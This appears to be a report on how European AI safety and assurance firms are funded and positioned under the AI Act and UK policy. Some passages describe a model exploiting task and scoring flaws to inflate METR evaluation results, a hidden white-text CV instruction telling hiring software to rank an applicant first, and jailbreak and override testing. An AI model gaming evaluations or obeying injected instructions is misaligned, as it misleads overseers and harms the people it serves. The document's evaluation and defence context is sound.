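# Funding and positioning of AI safety and assurance companies in Europe

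## What AI safety and assurance companies sell, and how they are paid

Some AI safety and assurance companies test models before their developers release them. Others sell software that monitors AI systems in use, help businesses keep legally required records, or inspect and certify systems. Their customers range from frontier developers, the mostly American companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, to banks and manufacturers that only use AI. The European suppliers are mostly young and small. In *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) counted 84 specialised assurance companies in the country, up from 17 in a 2023 government study. The wider field had 524 suppliers, which together added about £1 billion to the economy.

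### Assurance and its techniques

The word "assurance" comes from accountancy. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) defines it as measuring, evaluating and communicating something about a system, process or organisation, which in the case of AI is its trustworthiness. Communication makes this a business, because a test result provides assurance only when a board, customer or regulator relies on it.

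A bank that wants to offer its customers a chatbot might buy any of four services. An evaluation is a structured test of what the chatbot can do or tends to do. For example, a tester might ask it a thousand questions about mortgages and count the wrong answers. Red teaming is an attempt to make the chatbot fail or misbehave, for instance by prompting it to reveal another customer's balance. Runtime monitoring starts when the chatbot goes live, with software that checks each answer before the customer sees it and can flag or block it. Certification is a formal statement by an outside body that the chatbot, or the bank's way of managing its AI, meets a published standard.

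The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 covers an organisation's management system for AI, meaning its procedures and responsibilities, so a certified company can still run a model that gives bad answers. Certifiers can in turn be accredited by a national body, UKAS in Britain, which checks that they are competent and impartial. When the UK government published its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), UKAS was still piloting accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers, and no UKAS-accredited organisation issued any of the existing certificates of competence in AI assurance.

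Buyers know some of these techniques much better than others. In a survey of British business leaders for DSIT, 98% were familiar with risk assessments and 94% with compliance audits, but only 35% with red teaming. Those figures date from 2024 and are probably too low now. In February 2026, *AI Safety & governance top10*, from the investor newsletter Red River Insights, compared red teaming to penetration testing, in which companies have long hired people to try to break into their computer networks.

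### Five kinds of supplier

Companies that evaluate frontier models sell reports to the developers of those models, and sometimes to governments. One European example is Apollo Research, a London company that looks for deceptive behaviour in models. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the usual arrangement. Outside teams apply their own methods to early versions of a model, sometimes with its safeguards removed or with access to its written reasoning, and OpenAI publishes summaries when it releases the model.

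Much of the value of such a report lies in the judgement behind the score, because a customer who sees only the score cannot tell whether it overstates or understates what the model can do. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes how METR, an American evaluator, estimated the length of task that GPT-5.4 could complete, measured by the time a human would need. The raw results gave about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had achieved some of its successes by exploiting flaws in the tasks or the scoring, and without those successes the estimate fell to about 6 hours. Scores also depend on how much text a model is allowed to use. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests frontier models, raised that limit tenfold in a simulated cyberattack, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising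 at the new limit.

Frontier AI auditing is a proposed, larger version of this service. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines it as rigorous third-party verification of developers' safety and security claims, with deep and secure access to non-public information. It would cover the developer's whole organisation, including unreleased models used internally.

Makers of red-teaming and runtime monitoring tools sell to companies that put AI into their own products, often through the security department. Giskard, a French company founded in 2021, sells automated red teaming. According to Giskard's *Pick a plan that suits your company's needs*, a basic software library is free, and the paid version is an annual subscription priced by the number of AI agents under test, with no limit on users or tests. A customer therefore pays more as it tests more agents, regardless of how many faults the software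 finds. Giskard lists the insurer AXA, the banks BNP Paribas and BPCE, and the tyre maker Michelin as customers. For runtime monitoring, the Spanish company Alinia sells guardrails, software that blocks false or rule-breaking outputs before they reach the user.

Compliance platforms are also software, but the buyer is usually the legal or compliance team. Red River Insights describes Fortiv, from Denmark, as a central place to manage risk assessments and regulatory reporting. It describes Daiki, from Austria, as a tool that automates the steps towards compliance with ISO standards and the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, particularly for medical technology. The customer gets an organised body of evidence, but somebody still has to test whether the underlying AI works well.

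Testing and certification bodies are much older than the AI industry. The German TÜV companies, which inspect cars, lifts and industrial plant, are the best known on the continent. A product's maker normally pays these bodies for a test report or certificate to show to buyers and authorities. The British Standards Institution (BSI) offers this type of service for AI. It examines a system's algorithms, models and datasets to verify that the system performs as intended, and it measures bias using a published standard so that others can repeat the work. The weakness of certificates, as the UK government points out, is that they are static. The certified practices may be out of date before the certificate expires, and a certified firm finds it harder to change its methods.

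Consultancies sell people's time. They write policies, train staff and help managers decide which checks they need, so the customer receives advice, often with an assessment. Examples include the big accounting and advisory networks, such as London-based PwC. DSIT counted 182 diversified firms in the British market. Advice can be valuable, but the UK government says that "without standards we have advice, not assurance."

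These categories overlap. DSIT's largest group of suppliers, 225 firms, consists of AI developers that sell assurance alongside their own systems, and Apollo Research now also builds monitoring software. It is more practical to distinguish suppliers by how much access they need, which ranges from documents alone to a model's full inner workings. Suppliers that need more access depend more on their customers' goodwill, because companies hesitate to show trade secrets to outsiders.

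### Four sources of money

An AI safety or assurance company can sell shares to investors, take grants from philanthropists, win grants and contracts from public bodies, or earn revenue from customers. Many do several of these at once. Each kind of funder can ask for something different in return.

Investors receive part of the company. A start-up's first main sale of shares to outsiders, the seed round, typically pays for building a product. Before the next, the Series A, investors usually expect some sign that customers will pay. Lead investors commonly also negotiate a board seat, regular financial information and a veto over major decisions such as a sale of the company. Investors expect to profit by selling their shares later, either to a buyer of the whole company or on a stock exchange, which puts pressure on the company to grow quickly.

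European AI safety start-ups have raised modest sums. The ten that Red River Insights listed in February 2026 had raised about €8 million each on average, compared with about €45 million for the ten energy start-ups it listed the month before. Billions Network, which had raised €30 million, pulled the AI safety average up, and the other nine averaged less than €6 million.

A valuation is the price that a funding round implies for the whole company. It is not money in the bank, and press reports often leave out whether it includes the new cash. The figure before the investment is the *pre-money* valuation, and the figure after it is the *post-money* valuation:

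$$\text{investors' share}=\frac{\text{new money}}{\text{pre-money valuation}+\text{new money}}$$

A company might raise $60 million "at a $500 million valuation". If the $500 million includes the new money, the new investors get 60/500, or 12%, of the company. If it doesn't, the company is worth $560 million after the round and they get 60/560, or about 10.7%. With 10 million existing shares, the company would sell about 1.36 million new shares at $44 each in the first case and 1.2 million at $50 each in the second. Each existing owner's percentage stake shrinks in the same proportion, which investors call dilution.

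Ownership percentages also understate what investors can claim in a disappointing sale. Investors usually buy preferred shares, so they recover their money before ordinary shareholders receive anything. In the simplest version, the investor with 12% takes the larger of the original $60 million and 12% of the sale price. If a buyer pays $200 million, the investor takes $60 million, which is 30% of the proceeds. The 12% is worth more only if the price exceeds $500 million. A high valuation therefore gives founders a reason to hold out for a high price, or to keep raising money until they can get one.

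Some safety companies try to protect their purpose from this pressure by becoming a public benefit corporation (PBC), an American form of for-profit company whose charter commits it to a stated public purpose. Delaware law, the usual model, requires directors to balance shareholders' financial interests against that purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. Only shareholders can sue to enforce this requirement, so the protection is weak if they do not care about the purpose. Apollo Research became a PBC in January 2026 and added board seats for directors independent of both the company and its funders (Apollo Research, 2026).

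A philanthropic foundation gets no shares in return for a grant. It can restrict the money to a particular project, ask for progress reports and expect the results to be public. Its main influence comes from deciding whether to renew the grant, so an organisation that depends on two or three grants has to keep its work interesting to the foundations that fund it.

Public money comes as grants or contracts. With a grant, the state chooses the problem and sets conditions. For its Fairness Innovation Challenge, DSIT gave more than £500,000 to four teams to develop ways of auditing AI for bias. It encouraged them to work with regulators, and their solutions were made public. The UK government has since set up an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund for tools to deal with highly capable systems, with a first round planned for spring 2026. With a contract, a public body buys a specified service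 as any other customer would, and can set the deadline and decide who sees the result. Neither normally gives the state ownership. Both tend to be slow, and a change in government priorities can end them.

Customers pay for the product, and a software subscriber can demand new features and reliable service or leave at the end of the year. Frontier developers have more leverage than subscribers because they control access to the models being tested. OpenAI offers all its outside assessors direct payment or credit for using its models, though some decline. Neither depends on the result. But OpenAI's published sample contract terms require assessors to get written approval before they publish, and treat an assessor's own findings about an unreleased model as OpenAI's confidential information.

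### Three legal settings

What customers must buy depends on where they sell. The European Union's AI Act applies in every member state and to foreign companies that place AI systems on the EU market. Its strict requirements apply to high-risk AI systems, such as those used for hiring or in medical devices. Providers of these systems must show compliance through a conformity assessment, carried out either by themselves or by an outside body. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for these systems.

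The United Kingdom has no comparable general law and relies on existing regulators and on legislation about data protection, equality, consumer rights and particular sectors. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that agreement on common international principles should come before a dedicated AI bill. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government has set no timetable for such a bill. The government may gain narrower powers sooner. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October ministers added a clause to a pending cybersecurity bill, and that this clause would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. AISI currently has no such right. *Guardrails for growth* (Business, Innovation,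 Science and Trade Committee, 2026) stresses that the institute is not a regulator and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee it access to models before release.

Switzerland is also outside the EU and is writing its own, lighter rules. Its government decided in early 2025 to ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI, an international treaty. *Bund zeigt Zwischenstand der KI-Regulierung* (Swiss IT Magazine, October 2026) reports that the government wants to limit general rules to matters of fundamental rights, such as data protection and non-discrimination, and to make other changes sector by sector. Public consultation on the binding part is due in spring 2027. Swiss and British companies that sell AI systems in the EU must still follow the AI Act. DSIT cites research suggesting that British buyers of assurance increasingly consider foreign laws, including the AI Act, when choosing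 what to buy.

People in the field disagree about which source of money will sustain these companies. Some expect regulation to create the market, because many businesses will pay for checks only when a law requires them. Others expect demand to come from businesses that hand work to AI agents and so have their own reasons to fear the agents' mistakes. A third view is that safety firms should work with frontier developers, who have the models that most need testing and the money to pay for it. A fourth is that public bodies should pay for evaluation, because the public bears the risk and a developer should not choose its own examiner.

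Three factual disputes are relevant to all of these views. The first is whether the AI Act has produced paying customers, or mainly predictions of them in investor presentations. The second is whether an evaluator can be independent of a company that pays its fees and controls what it can access. The third is who will end up owning Europe's AI safety companies once their early investors want to sell.

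## The view that regulation will create the market

People who expect regulation to create the market for AI assurance usually have product safety in mind. Nobody can sell a pacemaker in the European Union until an independent body has examined it, and many companies make their living from such examinations. On this view, most businesses will not pay an outsider to check their AI until a law, or a standard their customers insist on, gives them a reason to.

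The economic version of the argument comes from Frontier Economics, a consultancy that DSIT commissioned to study the British market. Its report, *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market*, lists four barriers to growth: information asymmetries, positive externalities, uncertainty about the AI market, and coordination failure. A bank considering an audit of its chatbot might meet all four. It cannot easily tell a good audit from a poor one. Part of the benefit goes to its customers, who don't pay for the audit. It does not know what AI it will be using in three years, and it would rather wait until its competitors have settled on a common method. A legal requirement with an agreed standard should ease all these problems, because every bank would then have to buy roughly the same audit at roughly the same time.

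DSIT's 2024 survey of 1,347 British business leaders fits this view. Only 44% felt comfortable demonstrating that their organisation's AI complied with existing UK rules. Most buyers of assurance wanted to protect their reputation, and DSIT concluded that consumers' choices give businesses no clear signal about which risks matter. Specialised assurance firms sold mainly to companies in financial services, life sciences and pharmaceuticals. Regulators have supervised those industries closely for decades, which is some evidence that regulation creates buyers, though that supervision isn't AI regulation.

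Supporters disagree about how much compulsion the market needs. British ministers have put more weight on standards and better-qualified suppliers than on new legal duties. In a statement to Parliament, they promised that a world-leading assurance market "will build confidence in and drive the adoption of AI" (Parallel Parliament, 2025). DSIT models its approach on cybersecurity, where assurance is worth nearly £4 billion to the British economy. A 2024 briefing from the Social Market Foundation, a think tank, went further and called for a three-year plan to introduce mandatory assurance standards, harmonised with the EU and the United States. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a group of British regulators, treats regulation as only one cause of the growth in assurance providers, which it attributes to the spread of AI and the need for AI systems to meet good governance standards.

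Some people close to the certification bodies think that the AI Act requires too little outside checking. In *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, Jacobs, Kuch and two colleagues (2026) point out that AI can make a product more dangerous. Yet the Act relies on older safety laws to determine which products are high-risk, and most of those laws predate the problem. All four work for Germany's national accreditation body, although they do not write on its behalf, and more outside assessment would mean more business for the companies it accredits. Still, the case of medical devices shows that the gap they describe is real.

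### Who checks a high-risk system

Article 43 of the AI Act determines who carries out a conformity assessment. The provider, meaning the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name, first has to establish why the system counts as high-risk. It can be high-risk because of its use, and Annex III lists such uses under eight headings: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. It can also be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, for which an older EU safety law requires an outside assessment.

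Suppose a Dutch company sells software that reads job applications and ranks the candidates. Employment is on the Annex III list. The Act exempts systems that only perform narrow procedural tasks, such as converting CVs to a common format, but not tools that profile people. The company must therefore follow a procedure called internal control. It checks that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, compares its own technical documentation with the rules on risk management, training data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and security, and confirms that it developed the software as the documentation describes. If it is satisfied, it signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and registers the system in an EU database.

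No outsider has to take part in this. The company may hire an auditor, but the auditor's opinion has no special legal status. A substantial modification of the software requires a new assessment, which the company also carries out itself.

A second company sells software that compares the faces of people entering a football stadium with photographs of banned fans. This is remote biometric identification, which Annex III also lists, under biometrics. Annex III doesn't cover software that only confirms that someone is who they claim to be, as when a phone unlocks. If the company has fully applied harmonised standards, or the European Commission's substitutes for them, known as common specifications, it can choose between internal control and a notified body. If neither exists, or the company has applied them only in part, it must use a notified body. The notified body audits the company's quality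 management, examines the technical documentation and later returns for further audits.

Because the standards are still missing, providers of biometric systems for now need an outside assessor, known as a notified body. Once the standards arrive, providers will have a way to do without one. When police, immigration or asylum authorities are going to use the system, a public market surveillance authority takes the place of the notified body, so private assessors lose the work on systems sold to some of the most obvious buyers of facial recognition.

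A third company makes software for finding tumours in X-ray images. EU law on medical devices already requires a notified body to assess most diagnostic software. The AI Act adds its requirements to that assessment rather than creating a separate procedure, so that the manufacturer deals with one assessor.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), makes it easier for established certifiers to assess AI. A body that already assesses medical devices may also assess their AI for 18 months from 27 July 2026, if the authorities have checked its independence and competence. It must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, and one application covers all the product laws under which it is already designated. BSI and the TÜV companies therefore have a head start over AI start-ups, which are more likely to sell them testing tools or help manufacturers prepare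 for assessment.

The link to older law can also leave dangerous AI outside the high-risk category. Custom-made medical devices are mostly exempt from outside assessment, even in the highest risk class, unless they are implants. Jacobs and colleagues give the example of custom-made software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment, where a mistake could kill the patient. Device law does not require a notified body to assess this software, so the AI Act's product rules do not treat its AI as high-risk.

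### How much work is left for outside assessors

Providers always assess their own systems under seven of the eight Annex III headings. Under the eighth, biometrics, they may also be able to avoid a notified body once standards exist. The Omnibus lists codes for the types of system that a notified body can apply to assess, with three for biometrics, eleven for product laws, and none for hiring, credit scoring or education.

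Even products do not always need outside assessment. Some EU product laws let manufacturers do their own assessment if they follow harmonised standards. Recital 20 of the EU's amendment confirms that manufacturers keep this option when they add a high-risk AI system to the product. However, the amended Article 43 requires them to also apply harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all of the AI Act's technical requirements, so the option is of little use until those are available.

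The Omnibus also removed machinery from the scope of the Act's own assessment rules. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery law. Certifiers may keep this work, because that law itself requires outside assessment of machines whose safety functions use self-evolving machine learning.

The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, now also supervises most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, along with AI inside very large online platforms and search engines. Recital 35 and Article 75 make the Commission responsible for assessing a small group of these systems before they go on sale, namely high-risk systems for which Article 43 already requires an outside assessment.

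Suppose a frontier developer uses its own model to build a system that recognises callers' emotions from their voices. Emotion recognition counts as biometrics, so the system needs an outside assessment unless the developer fully applies harmonised standards. The developer would apply to the Commission, which must pass the work to a notified body. The notified body acts on the Commission's behalf, and the Commission can withdraw the job if the body does it badly. The developer pays the notified body directly.

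Few systems will take this path. For developers that build on their own models, Article 75 excludes regulated products, critical infrastructure and much of policing and justice. Most of the remaining high-risk uses do not require an outside assessor, which leaves nearly nothing but biometrics. General-purpose models themselves do not go through conformity assessment, and their developers can use the voluntary Code of Practice to show compliance.

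### Selling to companies that assess themselves

The case for a regulation-driven market depends mostly on companies that assess their own compliance. They need the same kinds of evidence as companies that are assessed by a notified body, and authorities can fine them up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaking the rules on high-risk AI.

The Dutch CV company could buy help with almost every part of its file. A compliance platform can use a questionnaire to establish whether the Act applies, keep a register of risks and who is dealing with them, and assemble the technical documentation from records the company's engineers already hold. A consultant can write the quality management procedures. A testing company can measure whether the ranking treats men and women differently, and monitoring software can collect the data the company needs after the sale. None of these suppliers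 has to be a notified body, which makes this market much easier for start-ups to enter than certification.

Governments can also enter this market more easily. The Omnibus instructs the Commission to provide a simplified documentation form for smaller companies and, by 2 September 2027, a template for monitoring systems after sale. The AI Office must produce a questionnaire, including an automated version, for organisations that have to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights. In Britain, DSIT has been developing a free self-assessment tool called AI Management Essentials. A platform that offers little more than templates will struggle to charge for them.

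Data protection law also complicates testing for bias. To find out whether its software disadvantages an ethnic group, the CV company may need data on applicants' ethnicity, which the law normally restricts. The Omnibus allows such data to be processed when this is strictly necessary for detecting and correcting bias, and when other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. But no "other parties" may receive or access the data. Unless regulators decide that a contractor does not count as another party, an outside tester will have to supply software that runs inside the customer's systems, without seeing the records.

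One new source of demand lies outside the high-risk rules. Since 2 December 2026 the EU has banned the sale of AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers a general image generator if users can reproducibly get such material from it and the provider has no reasonable and adequate safeguards. The EU's examples of safeguards include "runtime prompt guardrails", content filters and abuse detection. Runtime monitoring companies sell these as standard products, but providers that need them to comply with the ban can also build their own.

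### Turning a legal requirement into a test

COMPL-AI, a set of tests for large language models, illustrates how companies connect technical evidence to the law. Researchers from ETH Zurich, the Sofia research institute INSAIT and the Zurich AI evaluation company LatticeFlow AI released it as open source in October 2024. It is commercially useful to LatticeFlow AI because a company that helps define what compliance means in practice is well placed to sell the measurements.

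In *COMPL-AI Framework* (2024), Guldimann and colleagues grouped the AI Act's obligations under six principles, including technical robustness and fairness, and translated these into narrower technical requirements. For each requirement, they looked for existing benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with a scoring rule. They ran the resulting suite of 27 benchmarks on 12 models.

Article 15 of the Act, for instance, requires a high-risk system to resist outsiders who try to change its behaviour by exploiting its weaknesses. For a language model, COMPL-AI turns this into resistance to cyberattacks. One of the benchmarks gives the model an instruction, then sends it messages that people wrote to make it abandon that instruction. A model that withstands 90 of 100 of these messages has a success rate of 0.9.

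That number would be useful to the CV company, because applicants have an incentive to hide a sentence in their CV, perhaps in white text on a white background, that tells the software to rank them first. But it doesn't settle whether the company complies. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of security, and a failure rate of one in ten that is harmless in a recipe assistant could ruin a hiring process. COMPL-AI has no legal authority to decide what is appropriate, and a good score doesn't give a company a presumption of compliance. A company gets that presumption if it follows common specifications, or harmonised standards that the EU has cited in its Official Journal. There are further routes for cybersecurity. The Omnibus confirms, for example, that a system that meets the EU's separate cybersecurity law for digital products can also count as meeting the cybersecurity requirements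 of Article 15.

COMPL-AI also has a narrower scope than the high-risk rules. It tests the underlying language model, while the rules apply to the whole hiring tool, including its instructions, its cut-off score and the recruiter who reads the ranking. One of COMPL-AI's fairness benchmarks checks whether a model's predictions about people's incomes depend on their sex, which is only distantly related to whether Dutch employers will overlook qualified women.

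A more useful test would run the actual tool on 1,000 CVs twice, changing only the names from men's to women's. If it shortlisted 300 CVs with men's names and 250 with women's, the women's selection rate would be 83% of the men's. The AI Act sets no numerical threshold for this ratio, so the company would still have to judge whether the result was acceptable and defend that judgement. Other duties, such as making sure that a recruiter can understand and overrule the ranking, can hardly be tested with a benchmark.

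The models COMPL-AI originally scored are long obsolete, but their scores show how an average can be misleading. Reuters reported in October 2024 that models from Alibaba, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Mistral all averaged at least 0.75 out of 1. On discriminatory output, however, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.46 and Alibaba's Qwen1.5 72B Chat scored 0.37. An employer choosing a model for recruitment would have cared far more about those two scores than about the averages.

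Bad metrics are a wider problem in this market. DSIT cites the World Privacy Forum, an American research group, which found that more than 38% of the AI governance tools it reviewed mentioned, recommended or incorporated problematic metrics that could cause harm. If the law requires evidence but nobody checks its quality, customers may well buy the cheapest tool that produces convincing documentation.

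### The size of the British market

The most detailed official estimate of the market's size comes from Britain, where no general AI law applies. DSIT put the gross value added of 524 suppliers at £1.01 billion for 2024. This measure is the value of what firms produce minus the goods and services they buy to produce it, so it is smaller than their total sales. The suppliers employed about 12,600 people.

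DSIT's 524 suppliers include specialised companies, AI developers, diversified firms and 33 "in-house adopters", which are companies that use AI themselves. Developers and adopters together make up almost half of the total, so a buyer who wants an independent check has considerably fewer than 524 suppliers to choose from. The 84 specialised companies contributed £360 million, an average of about £4.3 million each, although most were small or very small. The count leaves out charities, universities and research institutes because they do not provide commercial services. The UK government's 2025 roadmap also mentions 161 "UK-based" assurance firms but does not explain how they relate to the 524.

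Frontier Economics expects the market to reach £6.53 billion by 2035 if it keeps growing at about the rate of the previous five years, even if many of the barriers remain. The roadmap has a much higher figure, £18.8 billion, on the condition that Britain deals with the barriers to widespread adoption of AI. Starting from £1.01 billion in 2024, the annual growth rate $g$ that each forecast needs is:

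$$1.01\times(1+g)^{11}=6.53 \quad\Rightarrow\quad g\approx 18.5\%$$

$$1.01\times(1+g)^{11}=18.8 \quad\Rightarrow\quad g\approx 30.5\%$$

A moderate difference in growth compounds over eleven years into a threefold difference in size. The two forecasts are still close in 2026, at about £1.4 billion and £1.7 billion, so actual sales cannot yet show which is better. The evidence behind them is also getting old. Imperial College London dates the Frontier Economics study to May 2024, before the AI Act entered into force and well before businesses began to use AI agents on a large scale.

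Both forecasts are weak support for the idea that regulation will create the market, because the lower one extends a past trend and the higher one depends on more businesses adopting AI. DSIT estimates that possible demand exceeded the market's turnover by £1.08 billion to £5.05 billion, but that range is too wide to show much about what customers would actually pay. DSIT also found that Britain's assurance market was larger, relative to the economy, than those of Germany and France. The AI Act's high-risk rules did not yet apply in 2024, so this comparison does not test their effect, but it does show that a sizeable industry can grow without them.

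### Why Britain began with people

The UK government plans to make AI assurance more trustworthy and expects demand to follow. It considered three ways to do this. It could certify or register individual professionals, as in some other occupations. It could certify processes, giving a firm a quality mark for how it carries out bias audits, for example. Or it could have the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) accredit whole firms. The plan did not include certifying AI products.

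The government judged that the market was not ready for certified processes. Assurance firms often combine several methods to suit one customer, and experts do not yet agree on the best methods, so a quality mark could suggest a consensus that doesn't exist. The government was also concerned about cost. Approval under the Common Criteria, an international certification scheme for the security of computer products, took an average of six months to a year, and many firms avoided it because of the price. Accrediting firms was also a problem, because it is difficult to write one set of requirements for both a company that tests models and one that writes policies, and there were few standards to accredit them against.

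Certifying people seemed a more practical place to start. A qualified auditor can do many kinds of job, and the qualification remains useful when methods change. The government had a precedent in the UK Cyber Security Council, which sets professional standards for security specialists. The government proposed to begin with auditors, whose work is better established than the rest of the field. But a profession needs training courses, and few suitable ones existed. Research with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, found that assurance providers mostly trained auditors themselves, because outside courses were expensive or of little practical use.

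In June 2026, the government launched a consortium to do this work. According to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT, chairs it, and techUK, the technology industry's trade association, leads its industry advisory group. In its first year, the consortium is to produce a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework, and a map of the information that assurance providers need from their customers. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* describes the ambition as a "trusted, credible and globally respected AI assurance profession". BCS already favoured creating such a profession, having earlier called for AI assurance professionals to be registered.

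techUK's *One year on* reports that all three tasks were under way a year after the roadmap. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute, was leading a new Centre for AI Measurement connected with the government's innovation fund. AISI has taken a technical approach to the problem of access to information, piloting secure enclaves with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy technology. These enclaves are protected computing environments in which evaluators can test a model without exposing confidential material.

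The information map could matter more to small assurance firms than the code of ethics, because they could at least cite agreed expectations when a customer refuses to show them training data or the inner workings of a model. The government has said it will look for ways to put the resulting guidelines into practice, but so far nothing obliges a customer to follow them or to hire an assurance firm.

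## The view that business customers will create the market

Founders and venture investors who back AI monitoring companies argue that businesses that let AI talk to their customers or operate their computers will pay for protection even if the law does not require it, because the AI's mistakes cost them money.

An online bank could estimate what that protection is worth. Suppose its chatbot has 2 million conversations a year, and in one of every 10,000 it makes a costly mistake, such as promising a refund that the customer isn't due. Each mistake costs the bank €500. Monitoring software catches 80% of the mistakes, but it also blocks a good answer in one of every 1,000 conversations, and each of those costs €10 because an employee has to take over. The bank should then be willing to pay up to €60,000 a year:

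$$2{,}000{,}000\times(0.0001\times 0.8\times 500-0.001\times 10)=60{,}000$$

Now suppose the bank replaces the chatbot with an AI agent that can move money by itself, and the average mistake costs €5,000. With the other numbers unchanged, the software is worth €780,000 a year. This is the main reason investors became interested when businesses began to use agents.

Red River Insights cites OpenClaw, a free personal agent that became popular in January 2026, as an early example of what can go wrong. Cisco found that malicious add-ons were stealing users' data, and the security company Bitsight detected more than 30,000 copies exposed on the internet within 12 days. But most users of agents at that time were individuals or small companies, so the episode is better evidence of the danger than of what large businesses will pay to avoid it.

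### White Circle

The Paris start-up White Circle has made this case to investors and raised $11m in seed funding. Its founder, Denis Shilov, became known in 2024 for showing publicly that a single attack could get past the safety filters of every leading model. Anthropic, OpenAI and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face then contacted Shilov, who joined Anthropic's programme that rewards outsiders for finding weaknesses, as The Next Web reported in *White Circle raises $11m Seed for production AI control platform* (2026). Shilov concluded that such attacks were only part of the problem, because companies were building models into their daily work and had few ways to control what the models did there.

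White Circle's software sits between a company's users and its AI model. The company writes its own rules or adapts a template. When a user sends a message, White Circle's models check it against the rules, and they check the reply before the user sees it. They can flag, rewrite or block either, and the company can slow down or ban users who keep breaking the rules. The company can also send corrections to White Circle to make the checks more accurate.

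Agents need more checking than chatbots because one request can lead to hundreds of linked decisions that look harmless separately. An agent might open a confidential file, visit a website and fill in a form there, and only by looking at these steps together can one see that it is sending the file to a stranger. White Circle therefore examines the whole sequence of steps (Dina, 2026, *White Circle raises $60M to supervise AI agents in real time*). The company says this takes 100 to 400 times as many calls to its software per interaction as a chatbot needed in 2023, and that its models must judge long sequences in under 100 milliseconds. An agent that waited 100 milliseconds for each of 400 checks would be delayed by 40 seconds.

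White Circle's best-known customer is Lovable, whose users build software by describing what they want. It also counts two large, unnamed digital banks and companies in law and education as customers. By May 2026 it had 20 staff and had processed more than a billion requests. If all the requests had come from agents that needed 100 to 400 requests per interaction, a billion would represent only 2.5 to 10 million interactions. The company disclosed neither its revenue nor its valuation at the time.

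White Circle's $11 million seed round, announced that month, attracted attention because of who invested. Nolan (2026), in *White Circle raises $11 million to stop AI models from going rogue*, names Romain Huet, who runs developer experience at OpenAI; Durk Kingma, an OpenAI co-founder now at Anthropic; and co-founders of the French developer Mistral and of Hugging Face. These investors know the weaknesses of AI models unusually well, though some of their employers make the models that White Circle checks. Arghire, in *White Circle Raises $11 Million for AI Control Platform*, described the money as coming from angel investors, individuals who invest their own money. Venture firms also invested, and Dina names one of them, Hummingbird, as the lead investor.

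Less than seven months later, on 8 December 2026, Tech.eu's *White Circle raises $60M at a $500M valuation* (2026) reported that DST Global Partners had led the company's Series A, with the venture firms BOND and QuantumLight also investing. If these investors bought only new shares, they own about 11% or 12% of White Circle. The company plans to spend much of the money on GPUs, the chips that run AI models, because suppliers are quoting delivery times of several months. It also remains on good terms with the developers. In December it launched a competition for customising AI models, with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Mistral as partners.

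### Geordie AI

Geordie AI, a London company, first finds out which AI agents a business is running. Security teams often don't know, because employees can install agents on their laptops and departments can switch them on inside software they already have. Geordie's product searches all these places, then maps the tools and data each agent can reach. An agent that can both read patient records and email outsiders, for example, would be a concern. A module called Beam then changes the information and instructions agents receive while they work, to keep them within the customer's rules.

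Geordie's founders came from the cybersecurity companies Darktrace and Snyk. In September 2025 Geordie announced a $6.5 million seed round led by General Catalyst and Ten Eleven Ventures, a cybersecurity investor that had backed Darktrace. Dave Palmer of Ten Eleven argued that many heads of security were holding back from AI agents because they could not see what the agents were doing. By this argument, businesses buy security to use more AI as well as to avoid losses.

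In May 2026 the London venture firm Balderton Capital led a $30 million Series A for Geordie AI. Crosspoint Capital joined as a new investor, and both seed investors also took part. Balderton partner James Wise joined the board. Kahn (2026), in *Geordie AI raises $30 million Series A to be 'air traffic control'*, used company filings to estimate a post-money valuation of about $180 million, which would mean the round bought about 17% of the company. Kahn thought it was probably the largest Series A ever raised by a European cybersecurity start-up. White Circle, which also sells to security teams, raised twice as much six months later.

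Geordie had about 30 customers by then, including the financial data company AlphaSense, which runs tens of thousands of agents. Geordie AI's *Geordie Raises $30M to Help Enterprises Securely Adopt Agentic AI at Scale* (2026) reports that annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its subscriptions, grew by 1,300%, or fourteenfold, in the first five months of 2026. The company doesn't give the starting figure, so revenue could have grown from $50,000 to $700,000, for example, or from $1 million to $14 million.

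One sale shows how hard it is to separate commercial demand from demand created by law. Owkin, a French-American biotechnology company, bought Geordie's software to keep track of its agents. Comfort, in *Geordie AI Raises $30M Series A*, adds that Owkin used it to show prospective pharmaceutical customers that it was in line with the AI Act. Owkin had a commercial reason to satisfy these customers, but without the Act they would have asked about something else.

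### Safe Intelligence and formal verification

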